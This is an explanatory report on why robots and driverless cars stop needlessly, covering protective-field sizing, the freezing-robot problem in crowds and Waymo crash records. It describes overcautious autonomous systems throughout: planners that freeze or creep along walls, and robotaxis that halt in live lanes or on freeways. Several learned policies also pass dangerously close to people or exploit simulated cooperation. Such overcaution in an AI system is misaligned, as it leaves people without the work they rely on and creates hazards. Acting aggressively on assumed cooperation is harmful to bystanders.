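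At 120 intrusions an hour, the robot spends 1,440 seconds of each hour on stops, or 40% of its time. The middle field reduces that to 13%, but the robot also moves 20% slower, at 0.8 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s. The smallest field nearly eliminates stops but halves the speed.

| Field | Speed | Lost to stops | Lost to lower speed | Total loss | Total loss with a tenth of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
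| 1.77 m | 1.0 m/s | 40% | 0% | 40% | 4% |
| 1.48 m | 0.8 m/s | 13% | 20% | 33% | 21% |
| 1.08 m | 0.5 m/s | 3% | 50% | 53% | 50% |

The robot loses the least work with the middle field on the busy site and with the largest field on the quiet one. Adding the losses from stopping and from slowing down overstates the total by up to three percentage points, because a stopped robot isn't also moving slowly, but correcting for this doesn't change the order. If all the traffic rises and falls together, the losses with the largest and middle fields are equal when the largest has 90 intrusions an hour.

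The result depends at least as much on where people walk as on how many there are. If people crossed the floor evenly in all directions, the number who entered a circular field would be proportional to its radius. From largest to smallest, the three fields would then have about 120, 100 and 73 intrusions an hour, and total losses of 40%, 53% and 74%. Shrinking the field reduces the total loss only if the smaller field no longer covers a place where many people walk. An owner who knows how many people walk through the building but not which routes they take can't tell whether a smaller field would help.

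The 50% loss also applies only to a robot that is always moving. A robot that spends half its shift waiting for someone to load it loses much less work by driving slowly, which favours smaller fields.

All three fields satisfy the separation formula, so they protect people equally well if its assumptions hold, but not if they fail. A child who runs into the slow robot's path may still reach it before it stops, but the robot will be moving at no more than 0.5 m/s, with at most a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 1.0 m/s. An owner who chooses the large field so that the robot can move faster also accepts harder collisions in cases the standard doesn't cover.

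### The Fraunhofer study of two working cells

Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute, tried to settle the choice using observed traffic. They studied robot cells, the fixed workplaces that hold an arm and its equipment. A laser scanner monitors a protective field around the arm and a wider warning field around that. The arm moves at full speed when both fields are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person reaches the protective field.

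The researchers mounted a depth camera, which records distance as well as colour, overlooking both fields. Software located 18 points on each person's body, tracked each person from frame to frame and projected their position onto the floor. A further step classified each person's activity as work at the cell or unrelated traffic. Over several production shifts, this produced a heat map of where people spent their time.

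The software then replayed the recorded walks against each candidate field and counted the stops each field would have caused. Every candidate had to satisfy the separation formula, which also determined the robot's speed. The software recommended the field with the least total time lost, counting both stops and lower speed, as in the table above. Replaying the same walks for every candidate was sensible because differences in foot traffic between days couldn't favor one field over another.

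A safety engineer reviewed the recommendation and put it through the normal acceptance tests. The camera never controlled the robot. If it miscounted people, the field would be less productive, but the scanner would still protect them as before. The companies insisted on this separation before letting the researchers install anything in a working cell.

In both cells, workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture that holds the workpiece, and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone. For one cell, the study reports that the safety distance could be cut by about 17%, from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

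The 9% gain is hard to interpret. Confidentiality agreements with the companies kept the researchers from publishing the full data, and they give no stop counts and no definition of productivity. The published figures also don't show where the gain came from. With the round numbers used earlier, shortening the field from 1.744 to 1.435 m would force the robot to slow down by about 22%, so the cell would have to avoid a great many stops to be more productive overall. Alternatively, the old field may have been longer than the robot's speed required, in which case part of the gain came from correcting an overcautious installation. Bajrami and colleagues call results from two cells indicative rather than representative.

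The 9% figure at least comes from working production cells, which is rare in this field. It is much smaller than the cited savings of up to 26.5% in task time from zones that change size while the arm moves, but the developers of that method tested it under idealised conditions.

The companies' reactions may be the most useful finding. Fraunhofer IPA (2023) had presented the camera system, called Robo-Dashcam, at an open day in September 2023, yet the researchers could not recruit any test customers beyond these two. Recruiting each company took a lot of persuasion, and companies worried about data protection. Even the two participants were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Someone has to take responsibility for shrinking a field that is too large, but nobody has to sign for leaving it in place,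 even though it reduces output slightly every day.

Bajrami and colleagues conclude that companies should use the method before a cell goes into operation, so that there is no approved safety case to reopen. This doesn't fit well with their own findings that nobody knows the traffic when a cell starts work and that a good field for one cell doesn't seem to transfer to another. A company could observe the site beforehand, but people may well walk differently once a robot is there. A trial period with a provisional field, followed by a planned second approval, would fit the evidence better, though the company would have to pay for two assessments.

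### What integrators report

System integrators, the firms that design and install such cells, also see safety rules as a limit on performance. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of German integrators by Thomas Bauernhansl, Marco Huber and Werner Kraus, in which 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often (45.8%). Of the implementation problems they reported, 43.8% directly concerned the risk assessment, which they found slow and largely subjective.

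In the same survey, 66% of respondents said that safety data would help them with a risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use such data to reassess a cell already in operation. The researchers met the same reluctance on the shop floor.

Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) reports similar findings from a survey of 203 specialists across Europe, including users, manufacturers and integrators. Of the participants with experience of risk assessment, 53% found current safety technology inadequate for robots without fences. Only 50 people answered the question about difficulties in risk assessment, and 66% of them reported problems with processes, such as balancing safety against performance. Experts interviewed alongside the survey estimated that large companies spend over 20% of their engineering effort on safety compliance for robots without fences. They also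 asked for risk assessments based on what people are likely to do rather than on theoretical scenarios.

These surveys record opinions, so their percentages don't measure how much the standards reduce output or how many injuries they prevent. Integrators have an interest in looser rules because they sell robot cells. The institute has an interest too, since Kraus co-wrote both the integrator survey and the camera study, and a finding that customers want safety data helps to justify a product that collects it. But the low figure of 32% goes against that interest, which makes it more credible.

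According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, engineers typically set one constant speed based on the worst possible collision at a workplace. The robot then works at that speed all day, even when nobody is near it, which explains some of the frustration.

### When the field moves with the robot

When a service robot drives, its protective field moves with it. The formula still holds, but v is now the speed of the whole machine. *Safety of machinery* (2024), the British Standards Institution's summary of the changes in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, lists a new calculation for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown.

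When the standard for a particular type of machine differs from ISO 13855, ISO gives the machine's own standard precedence, so not all makers of mobile robots have to use the full distance. The MiR250's default field reaches 0.78 m ahead at speeds of up to 0.9 m/s. With the reaction time, braking and margin from the table, a robot moving at 0.9 m/s would need 0.58 m to stop short of a person standing still, but 1.62 m if that person walked towards it. The MiR250 may well react and brake faster than the example, but its field still looks better suited to people who stand still or watch where they are going than to someone who walks into its path while reading a phone. The shorter field also makes it much easier for the robot to get through a building without constant stops.

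A delivery robot may also have to brake more gently than an arm, whose base is bolted down, because it may be carrying a tray of soup or crossing a wet floor. If it can brake at only 1 m/s², half the rate in the table, it needs a field of 2.82 m to travel at 1.0 m/s. Many corridors are narrower than that, so somebody would be in its field almost every time it turned into one from a side passage.

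The required distance is even harder to calculate for robots that walk. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) says that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride when the stop signal arrives, so the designer has to measure many stops and use the slowest. The robot can also walk towards the light curtain meant to keep people away, so its speed must be added to the person's. The paper deals with this by restricting the robot's route and speed, and presents the resulting distance as a worst-case estimate rather than a certified value.

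The scanner can't detect anyone behind a wall, so at a doorway the field protects people only once the scanner has a clear view of them, however long the field is. If a door frame hides a person until they are 1.0 m from the robot, the reverse formula permits only 0.43 m/s. In a 50 m corridor with ten such doors, a robot that slows to that speed for 2 m at each door takes about 76 seconds instead of 50, even if the corridor is empty. This ignores the time it needs to slow down and speed up. A robot that doesn't slow down saves those 26 seconds but may not stop in time if someone steps out.

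Unlike a fixed arm, a mobile robot can also steer around people. If its field shrinks at lower speeds, it may creep past someone it would otherwise have to stop for. It doesn't need a single compromise between field size and speed for the whole building. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* considers a similar choice for robots that fasten collars to aircraft fuselages, comparing an autonomous robot that has a fully dynamic safety space with versions that use fixed sensors or a fence.

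Bajrami and colleagues suggest that their method would suit mobile manipulators, which are arms on driving platforms. These already carry cameras and switch fields between workstations, so observed traffic could determine which field the robot uses at each one. The researchers expect companies' reluctance to change an approved field to matter much less for these robots. They have not tested this, and some reluctance may remain because somebody still has to approve every field in the set. If the robot adapted its fields by itself while working, the camera software would have to meet the reliability requirements for safety equipment, which is much harder than advising an engineer.

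Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements of how much work mobile service robots lose to protective stops, but the MiR250's specifications allow a rough estimate. With a full load, the robot needs 9.5 m to reach 2 m/s, which takes almost five seconds longer than driving that distance at full speed. It also waits two seconds after the field has cleared. The robot therefore loses about seven seconds each time it stops from full speed, plus however long the person stays in the way.

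If each stop takes 12 seconds, the robot would have to stop 30 times an hour to lose a tenth of its working time. Fifty stops in an eight-hour shift would take ten minutes, or about 2% of the shift. Staff would notice fifty stops, but the robot in the corridor with ten doors loses a third of its travelling time without stopping, and a log that records only stops would not show that loss.

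## Why do robots stand still in crowds they could get through?

A robot can stop in a crowd even when its protective field is empty. Its route-planning software predicts where people will walk over the next few seconds and searches for a path that avoids all of them. If it finds none, the robot waits or swings back and forth between blocked directions. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem, in which the planner rates every forward path as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. A person can usually get through the same crowd, so many of these stops are unnecessary.

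### How two people can block a corridor on paper

A basic planner predicts each person's path separately. It assumes that a walking person will keep the same speed and direction, and it allows for error. This allowance grows the further ahead the planner predicts, because there are no new measurements to correct the forecast.

As an invented example, suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 m wide, each 0.75 m from the nearest wall. There is about a metre of free floor between their shoulders, and the robot is 0.6 m wide. The planner's estimate of each person's sideways position is accurate to within 0.2 m, and this error grows by 0.4 m for every second of prediction. Three seconds ahead, each person could be up to 1.4 m to either side of the predicted position. The person on the left could be anywhere from the left wall to 2.15 m across, and the person on the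 right anywhere from 0.85 m across to the right wall. These ranges cover the whole corridor, so the planner finds no safe place to drive. Even if the people had no width, the predicted gap would be too narrow for the robot little more than half a second ahead.

Researchers first tried to shrink the uncertainty with better models of how individuals walk. Du Toit and Burdick kept it fixed at the sensor error, reasoning that the robot would replan long before its forecast went out of date. At a constant ±0.2 m, the robot in the corridor would just fit through the gap. But Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, note that cautious error bounds can still leave a planner with no permissible path if it treats them as hard limits.

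### Why perfect prediction is not enough

In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) claimed that a robot would freeze in a dense crowd even if it knew exactly where each person was going to walk.

The planner scores every possible robot path by its length and adds penalties for collisions. Even with perfect prediction, people's future paths are fixed lines on the floor, and the robot has to fit its own line between them. Each extra person in the same room takes up more of the floor, so the best remaining path gets longer or passes closer to somebody. Beyond some density, every path either goes through a person or takes a long detour. Uncertainty about where people will go makes this worse.

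Suppose three people are abreast in the 3 m corridor, each half a metre wide, with half a metre between neighbours. The 0.6 m robot can't fit through either gap, and a perfect forecast wouldn't help. But if the person in the middle moves 30 cm to one side, the gap on the other side widens to 80 cm. People often make room for each other this way. In recordings that Trautman reproduces, a group walking shoulder to shoulder spreads out to let a single oncoming pedestrian through.

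The claim depends on Trautman's definition of a "perfect" forecast, which is the path each person would take if the robot had no influence on them. A forecast that included people's reactions to the robot would already be a model of cooperation. The argument therefore shows that these planners leave out the cooperation every pedestrian relies on, not that prediction is useless. Better forecasts of individuals do help in sparse crowds, where nobody needs to make room.

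### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everybody's paths at once. Write f_R for the robot's path, f_1 to f_n for the paths of the n people, and z for everything the sensors have observed so far. The joint probability of a whole set of paths is

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z) · p(f_1 | z) · … · p(f_n | z).

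The terms on the right, from p(f_R | z) onwards, measure how natural each path is by itself, given where its owner has been and is probably heading. The interaction term ψ makes a set of paths less probable if it brings any two members of the crowd too close together. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For every pair and every moment, ψ contains a factor

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²),

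where d is the distance between the two, h sets the width of the safety margin and α sets the strength of the repulsion. Trautman chose α between 0.9 and 0.99, and based h on the closest that two pedestrians came to each other. The robot looks for the most probable set of paths, follows its own part of it for about a tenth of a second, and then repeats the calculation with new observations.

A head-on meeting between one robot and one person shows the effect. Let h be 0.4 m and α 0.99. Suppose that for either of them, a path that moves 0.4 m aside is 0.61 times as probable as going straight on, and a path that moves 0.8 m aside is 0.14 times as probable. At the moment of passing, the options compare as follows:

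| What happens | Probability of the separate paths | Interaction factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One moves 0.4 m aside | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| One moves 0.8 m aside | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Each moves 0.4 m, to opposite sides | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

When a robot and a person are on course to collide, both will most probably give way a little. A planner that predicts the person's path separately would assume that the person will go straight on and the robot must do all the avoiding. In a dense crowd, small shifts by several people can open a gap that separate forecasts would miss.

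### 488 runs through a lunchtime crowd

Trautman tested the idea in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel 6 m through the lunchtime crowd at no more than 0.3 m/s, while overhead cameras tracked the diners. Signs at the entrances announced the robot, but nobody told people how to behave. Human operators steered the robot by remote control in 85 of the 488 runs to provide a benchmark.

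Three of the planners differed mainly in how they predicted people's movements. One predicted each person's movement separately, using a sophisticated model. The basic joint planner added the interaction term but assumed each person had a single goal. The full joint planner also allowed for several possible goals, such as the pizza bar or the till. Trautman walked within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. He counted those runs as unsafe.

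| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prediction | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Basic joint planner | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Full joint planner | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The unadjusted percentages overstate the joint planners' advantage, because the separate-prediction planner was tested in denser crowds. Of its 126 runs, 58 were in the thesis's four densest groups, compared with 21 of 108 for the full joint planner. The last column adjusts for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each density to the separate-prediction planner's mix of crowds. On that basis, the full joint planner halves the share of unsafe runs, whereas the unadjusted figures show a cut of more than two thirds. The adjustment is rough, since the full joint planner made only five runs in the two densest groups, all of them unsafe.

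The robot with separate predictions often tried to creep along the walls instead of standing still, because its planner didn't account for people making room. It couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls, so the planner's overcaution led to dangerous driving as well as lost time.

A fourth planner, tested in 80 runs, literally froze. It drove straight ahead at the highest speed that kept the estimated collision probability below 30%. When the average density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre, it made no progress and in effect waited for the crowd to thin. That threshold can't be applied to other studies because Trautman rescaled his densities so that 1 meant a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. One of his captions mentions 20 people in 10 m².

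The trials have two other weaknesses. Trautman, who invented the joint planner, decided which runs were unsafe, and he knew which planner was in control. The joint planner also kept turning the robot on the spot while it searched for a way through, whereas the fourth planner left it motionless. Trautman remarks that people can't tell whether a motionless robot is waiting for them or switched off, so some of the joint planner's advantage in getting through may come from the visible turning, which any planner could copy.

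### Learned policies, 2017 to 2020

Trautman designed his interaction term by hand, while *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) used one learned from recordings of pedestrians. Other researchers dropped the explicit forecast and used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, usually in simulation.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, compared such a learned policy with a standard planner in a simulated corridor, supermarket and airport. They counted a robot as frozen if it moved forward at less than 0.2 m/s for ten seconds. The robot froze in 65 to 84% of runs with the standard planner and 5 to 17% with the learned policy. But with the learned policy it reached its goal in at most 24% of runs, because it usually got lost when people blocked its view of the walls. The researchers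 then added a routine that sends a lost robot to a spot with distinctive corners, where it can work out its position again. With this routine, the robot reached its goal in 61 to 68% of runs and froze in 3 to 28%.

Each run in these results ends as lost, frozen or successful, so a robot that gets lost early can't also count as frozen. Part of the fall in freezing may therefore reflect the rise in lost robots. Fan and colleagues counted a run as a success if the robot arrived. They reported no collision rate, so the results don't show how many necessary stops the learned policy missed while making fewer needless ones. They also ran the system in a real canteen at mealtime, but only as a demonstration.

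*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that is meant to keep a robot from freezing without relying on pedestrians to make room. The software identifies the pedestrians who are closing in on the robot, predicts where they will be shortly, and draws a boundary around those positions. The robot then turns just far enough to avoid the enclosed area, and passes behind people where it can. In the clearest test, a simulated pedestrian started 3 m away, walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it. The robot froze every time with three other methods and never with Frozone.

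That drop from 100% to 0% comes from scenes with one pedestrian. In a simulated corridor with 15 people, Frozone reached the goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for the best alternative. With five people moving at random, it did no better than a conventional planner. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't eliminate freezing unless people cooperate.

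Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, found that the crowd used in training can determine whether a learned policy takes excessive detours or passes too close to people. They trained the same policy, called SARL, in several simulated crowds and tested it on recordings of real pedestrians. After training in a dense corridor, it took excessive detours in 71% of runs, with one path almost 24 times as long as the human one. After training in a sparse corridor, it took shorter paths but came within 0.21 m of somebody in 21% of runs, closer than any two people in the recordings came to each other.

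### How the systems of 2025 and 2026 compare

One recent approach is to let people find the gaps. In *Following Is All You Need* (2025), the robot picks someone heading in the same direction and follows them, switching to another leader if the first stops or disappears from view. In one test scene, a robot using a well-known avoidance rule called ORCA hit a bicycle and then stood waiting for two people to pass, while the following robot crossed behind its leader. ORCA assumes that each side does half the avoiding, as *TASC* (2026) explains, so it works poorly when the other side does none.

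*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from single leaders to groups. A learned policy chooses a point to follow within a group moving in a suitable direction, and a conventional planner steers towards it while keeping clear of people. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) directs the robot towards gaps further ahead, on the general assumption that people will cooperate. This usually makes the robot's path slightly longer.

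Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, changed the training instead. Their policy loses points for coming close to people, but the penalty per person shrinks as more people surround the robot. Otherwise the penalties would add up in a dense crowd until standing still scored best.

*SICNav-Diffusion* (2025) plans the robot's movements together with people's likely responses. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a neural network that models how people affect one another and the robot.

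| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SICNav-Diffusion* | Real robot in a laboratory, up to 3 people, 10 runs per variant | Quicker and more direct than the alternatives with 2 or 3 people |
| *Following Is All You Need* | Real robot in a busy 150 m campus corridor, over 40 encounters | No collisions |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20 museum trials with a supervisor holding the robot's handle, and a run at Expo 2025 in Osaka | Got through dense crowds without retraining |
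| Zhang and colleagues | Simulation, 21 people in 9 m² | 86% reached the goal without a collision |
| *H2INT* | Simulation, 30 people who never give way | 88% success, 12% collisions |

No single test covers all five, so the table can't be used to rank them. Zhang and colleagues also ran ORCA and SARL in their simulation at the same density. ORCA reached 75%, even though it was given everyone's exact position and velocity, and SARL reached 10%.

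The newer learned planners rarely stand still. Zhang and colleagues' robot was stationary or nearly stationary less than 1% of the time and almost always reached its goal, but in about one run in eight at the highest density, it hit somebody on the way. All of *H2INT*'s failures with 30 people were collisions. These figures come from simulations without a protective field, and a real robot's safety controller would turn some of the collisions into stops. Even so, a low freezing rate is a poor measure of progress unless the collision rate is reported with it.

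There is still little evidence from real crowds. The table's tests with real people are far smaller than the cafeteria trials of more than a decade earlier, and a supervisor with a hand on the robot may affect both the robot and the crowd. *TASC* used a physical robot with virtual pedestrians, which tests the motors and steering but not whether people make room.

### When people do not make room

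A robot that relies on people to step aside may drive at someone who is looking at a phone, can't see the robot, or is in a wheelchair with a wall behind them. Zhu and colleagues point out that people may overlook a small robot.

Trautman anticipated part of this objection. He rejected a simpler model in which the robot picks its path first and then predicts how everyone else will adapt. That model assumes the robot can control the crowd, and he warned that it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The joint model gives the robot no priority. If a person keeps walking straight, the observations eventually outweigh the initial expectation that they will move aside, and the robot goes round them.

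This correction takes time. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s and a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s get 2.6 m closer every second. If the planner needs one second of observation to conclude that the person won't move aside, and the protective field is 1.77 m long, it has to start observing when they are about 4.4 m apart. In a crowd, other people often block the view at that distance. The cafeteria robot had more time because it moved at no more than 0.3 m/s.

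The interaction term also doesn't rule out contact. Suppose the person in the head-on example can't move. Of the options left in the table, the most probable is that the robot moves only 0.4 m aside, because the model gives the robot too low a probability of taking a wider detour. With 0.4 m between their centres, a robot 0.6 m wide would hit the person. A designer can correct this by making wide detours more probable for the robot, but the model will still trade distance against convenience, so the robot needs a separate safety system that can overrule the model.

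Trautman and Patel tried to estimate how far each person will yield. Their model gives everyone an intended path and a "flexibility", meaning their willingness to depart from it. Flexibility is the spread of the person's predicted positions around that path. If the spread is small, the model predicts that the person will hold their course and the robot will do most of the avoiding.

On 181 stretches of recorded pedestrian traffic, the robot using this model came within 0.21 m of somebody in 5% of runs, compared with 17% for SARL and 24% for a conventional planner that also took long detours. The recorded people couldn't react to the robot, so the result shows that the model can handle people who ignore the robot, but not that it can predict who will yield. The spread is also an indirect sign of willingness to yield. Somebody wandering while looking at a phone may have a wide spread because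 their path is hard to predict, and the model would then treat them as flexible although they haven't seen the robot. Trautman and Patel call their flexibility model impoverished. A turned head or a walking frame might be more informative, but the model doesn't use them.

Simulated crowds can hide this problem. Trautman and Patel report that an earlier version of the joint planner had no collisions in a popular simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on the recordings. They blame simulated people who yield too readily, which lets an aggressive robot avoid collisions. Some researchers therefore test with simulated people who never react to the robot. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) does this to stop the robot from exploiting their cooperation. This is a sensible way to find cases where a robot should have stopped but didn't. It is less useful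 for finding needless stops, because a robot that has learned that nobody yields will wait for gaps that real people would have opened. Real people may also take advantage of a robot that always yields. Zhu and colleagues ran simulations with both kinds of crowd, which is more informative than using either alone.

Even if a planner correctly predicted how everyone would cooperate, the robot would still have to stop whenever someone entered its protective field. At speeds of up to 0.9 m/s, the MiR250's field covers about 0.8 m² of floor ahead. If people stood at random, at an average of one per square metre, the field would contain at least one person about 55% of the time. The real figure could be lower because people may keep their distance from a moving machine, but the robot would still stop often. To make steady progress in such a crowd, it would have to be slow and light enough to touch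 people safely.

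## What happens when driverless cars stop where they should not?

While a delivery robot that freezes in a corridor holds up a few people, a driverless taxi (robotaxi) that freezes in a traffic lane can hold up buses and ambulances, and other drivers may run into it. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, which runs about 3,000 robotaxis in American cities and is a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

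A robotaxi may stop where it should not because its software is unsure what to do, for example at a junction where the traffic lights have failed. It may also stop because it has reached the edge of the area, or of the kind of road, that the company has prepared it for, or because a part such as a sensor or the battery has failed. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymos that idled in holiday gridlock until they ran out of charge, then blocked traffic for hours.

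When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, it requests remote assistance. A remote agent advises on the safest action, and the car usually drives on. The agent can't steer the car. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special team in the United States, which also handles crashes, can move a stopped car. The connection is quick, with a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

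The wait for a free agent can be much longer. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. That is enough as long as few cars need help at once. Outsiders can't check whether this is the case, because the seven companies that US senator Edward Markey (2026) questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

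### Why a traffic lane is a poor safe state

The minimal risk condition is a term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A level 4 car must reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who has campaigned for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition so that not every stop would qualify, says that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote advice where a human driver would not pause.

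When a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, its own motion is no longer a danger, but the traffic around it is still moving. Suppose a driver joins a motorway at 72 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stationary car and brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. That driver needs about 63 m to stop. If the stationary car is closer than that, the driver has to swerve and may hit someone else.

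But the car can only reach a better place by driving on despite the problem. A car that cannot determine what to do at an unlit traffic light can still detect the kerb and could pull over beyond the junction, whereas one with failed sensors or steering may have to stop where it is. The best place to stop therefore depends on the reason for stopping, and a car that responds to every uncertainty as if a sensor had failed will often stop in the wrong place.

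### What 78 serious crashes have in common

The Understanding AI newsletter article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Each crash injured somebody or set off an airbag. Waymo's driverless cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the back of a Waymo at a stop sign or red light | 24 |
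| Another vehicle hit the back of a moving Waymo | 13 |
| Another vehicle hit the back of a Waymo that was giving way | 6 |
| Another vehicle hit the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a passenger | 4 |
| A speeding car hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo | 1 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo in some other way | 12 |
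| Other vehicles collided without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

The first five rows together cover the 48 crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Half of these happened at stop signs and red lights, where every driver has to stop, so the total doesn't show that Waymos stop needlessly.

A rear-end crash happens the same way whether the car in front braked for a child or for a shadow. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, one second apart. The first brakes hard, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at about 33 km/h. The damage shows only that the driver behind was too close or too slow, so an investigator has to know what was in front of the first car to judge whether it needed to stop.

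Legal fault doesn't show whether a stop was necessary either, because a driver who follows too closely may be to blame for hitting a car that stopped for no reason. In one case, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a suspected emergency vehicle, though there may not have been one in the area. Another Waymo set off, stopped again and switched on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason. In Palo Alto, a cyclist crossing against a red light rode into the side of a Waymo that had stopped in the crosswalk to let the cyclist pass. They might have missed each other if the car had kept moving.

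The reviewers judged that Waymos' mistakes were nearly always "mistakes of excessive caution". The main possible exception was a car that hit a child near a school in California. The conclusion is plausible but rests on a handful of cases, since other drivers seem to have caused most of the 78 crashes. It also depends on Waymo's own crash reports, and their descriptions of a car yielding are hard to check without the video.

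Other companies' records contain too little information for a comparison. Zoox, a smaller American robotaxi company, reported five injury crashes over roughly the same period. In one, a Zoox car braked in a turning lane because an oncoming car had accelerated abruptly, and another vehicle hit the Zoox car from behind. Tesla redacts the crash narratives in its reports.

### Stopped on Highway 101, and on a teenager's foot

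On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US Highway 101, just south of San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo had not cleared the car for freeways. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 m past the entrance ramp, where the road has no shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles joined the freeway and drove round it.

A Honda SUV then tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. Nothing touched the Waymo, but the pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto a road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

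The car correctly detected that it shouldn't be on a freeway, but driving to the next exit would probably have been safer than stopping. Its rule about where it may drive evidently took priority over any assessment of where it could safely stop. A passenger in Miami described a similar stop in March 2026. Roadworks brought the car to the edge of its permitted area, and it braked hard and stopped diagonally across a freeway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck came, while other cars swerved round it. Waymo conceded that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence".

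In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h) and got out while it was still moving. The car braked hard, but one wheel rolled onto his right foot at 4 mph. The wheel stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted the car, but the foot wasn't broken.

The car was clearly right to brake, because someone was in danger, but it should not have stayed put afterwards, just as a robot arm should not lock its brakes with a hand underneath. But moving after a collision can be far worse. In 2023, after a crash left a woman trapped beneath a car from Waymo's rival Cruise, the car pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying still after hitting someone is therefore a sensible default, as long as the car or a remote agent can quickly find out whether a wheel is resting on them.

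### Waymo's overall injury record

Needless stops have to be weighed against the crashes that cautious driving prevents. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. It puts the reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death at 95%, or 55 crashes. That works out to about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,030, and about three serious ones instead of 58.

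For the comparison, the company multiplies human drivers' crash rate per mile by the distance its own cars drove. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) specifies that the human drivers are from the same areas and period, and that every crash counts regardless of fault. If a careless driver hits the back of a stopped Waymo and somebody is hurt, the crash counts against Waymo. The total therefore already includes any injuries from such collisions after needless stops, and it is still much lower than for human drivers.

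At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 380 injury crashes in 100 million miles. If they are hit from behind in more than about an eighth of those crashes, then Waymos, with 48 rear-end crashes, are hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers are. That seems likely, since rear-end collisions are common, but a direct comparison of the two rates would be better evidence. Rear-end crashes make up a large share of Waymo's total partly because its cars cause few crashes of other kinds.

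The comparison has limits. The company itself makes it, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data. Quartz also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Crash rates also exclude delayed ambulances and blocked trams, because these don't involve a collision. The main evidence on these harms comes from city records.

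### Complaints about stalled cars in 2022 and 2023

San Francisco's officials were complaining about stalled robotaxis years before the blackout of 2025. *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023) says they counted 92 reported incidents with Cruise cars in the second half of 2022, mostly on the city's most dangerous streets or on public transport routes. In January 2023, a resident posted a video of six Cruise cars that he said had stood at one junction for 20 minutes. Cruise said its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for long periods as part of their safety design.

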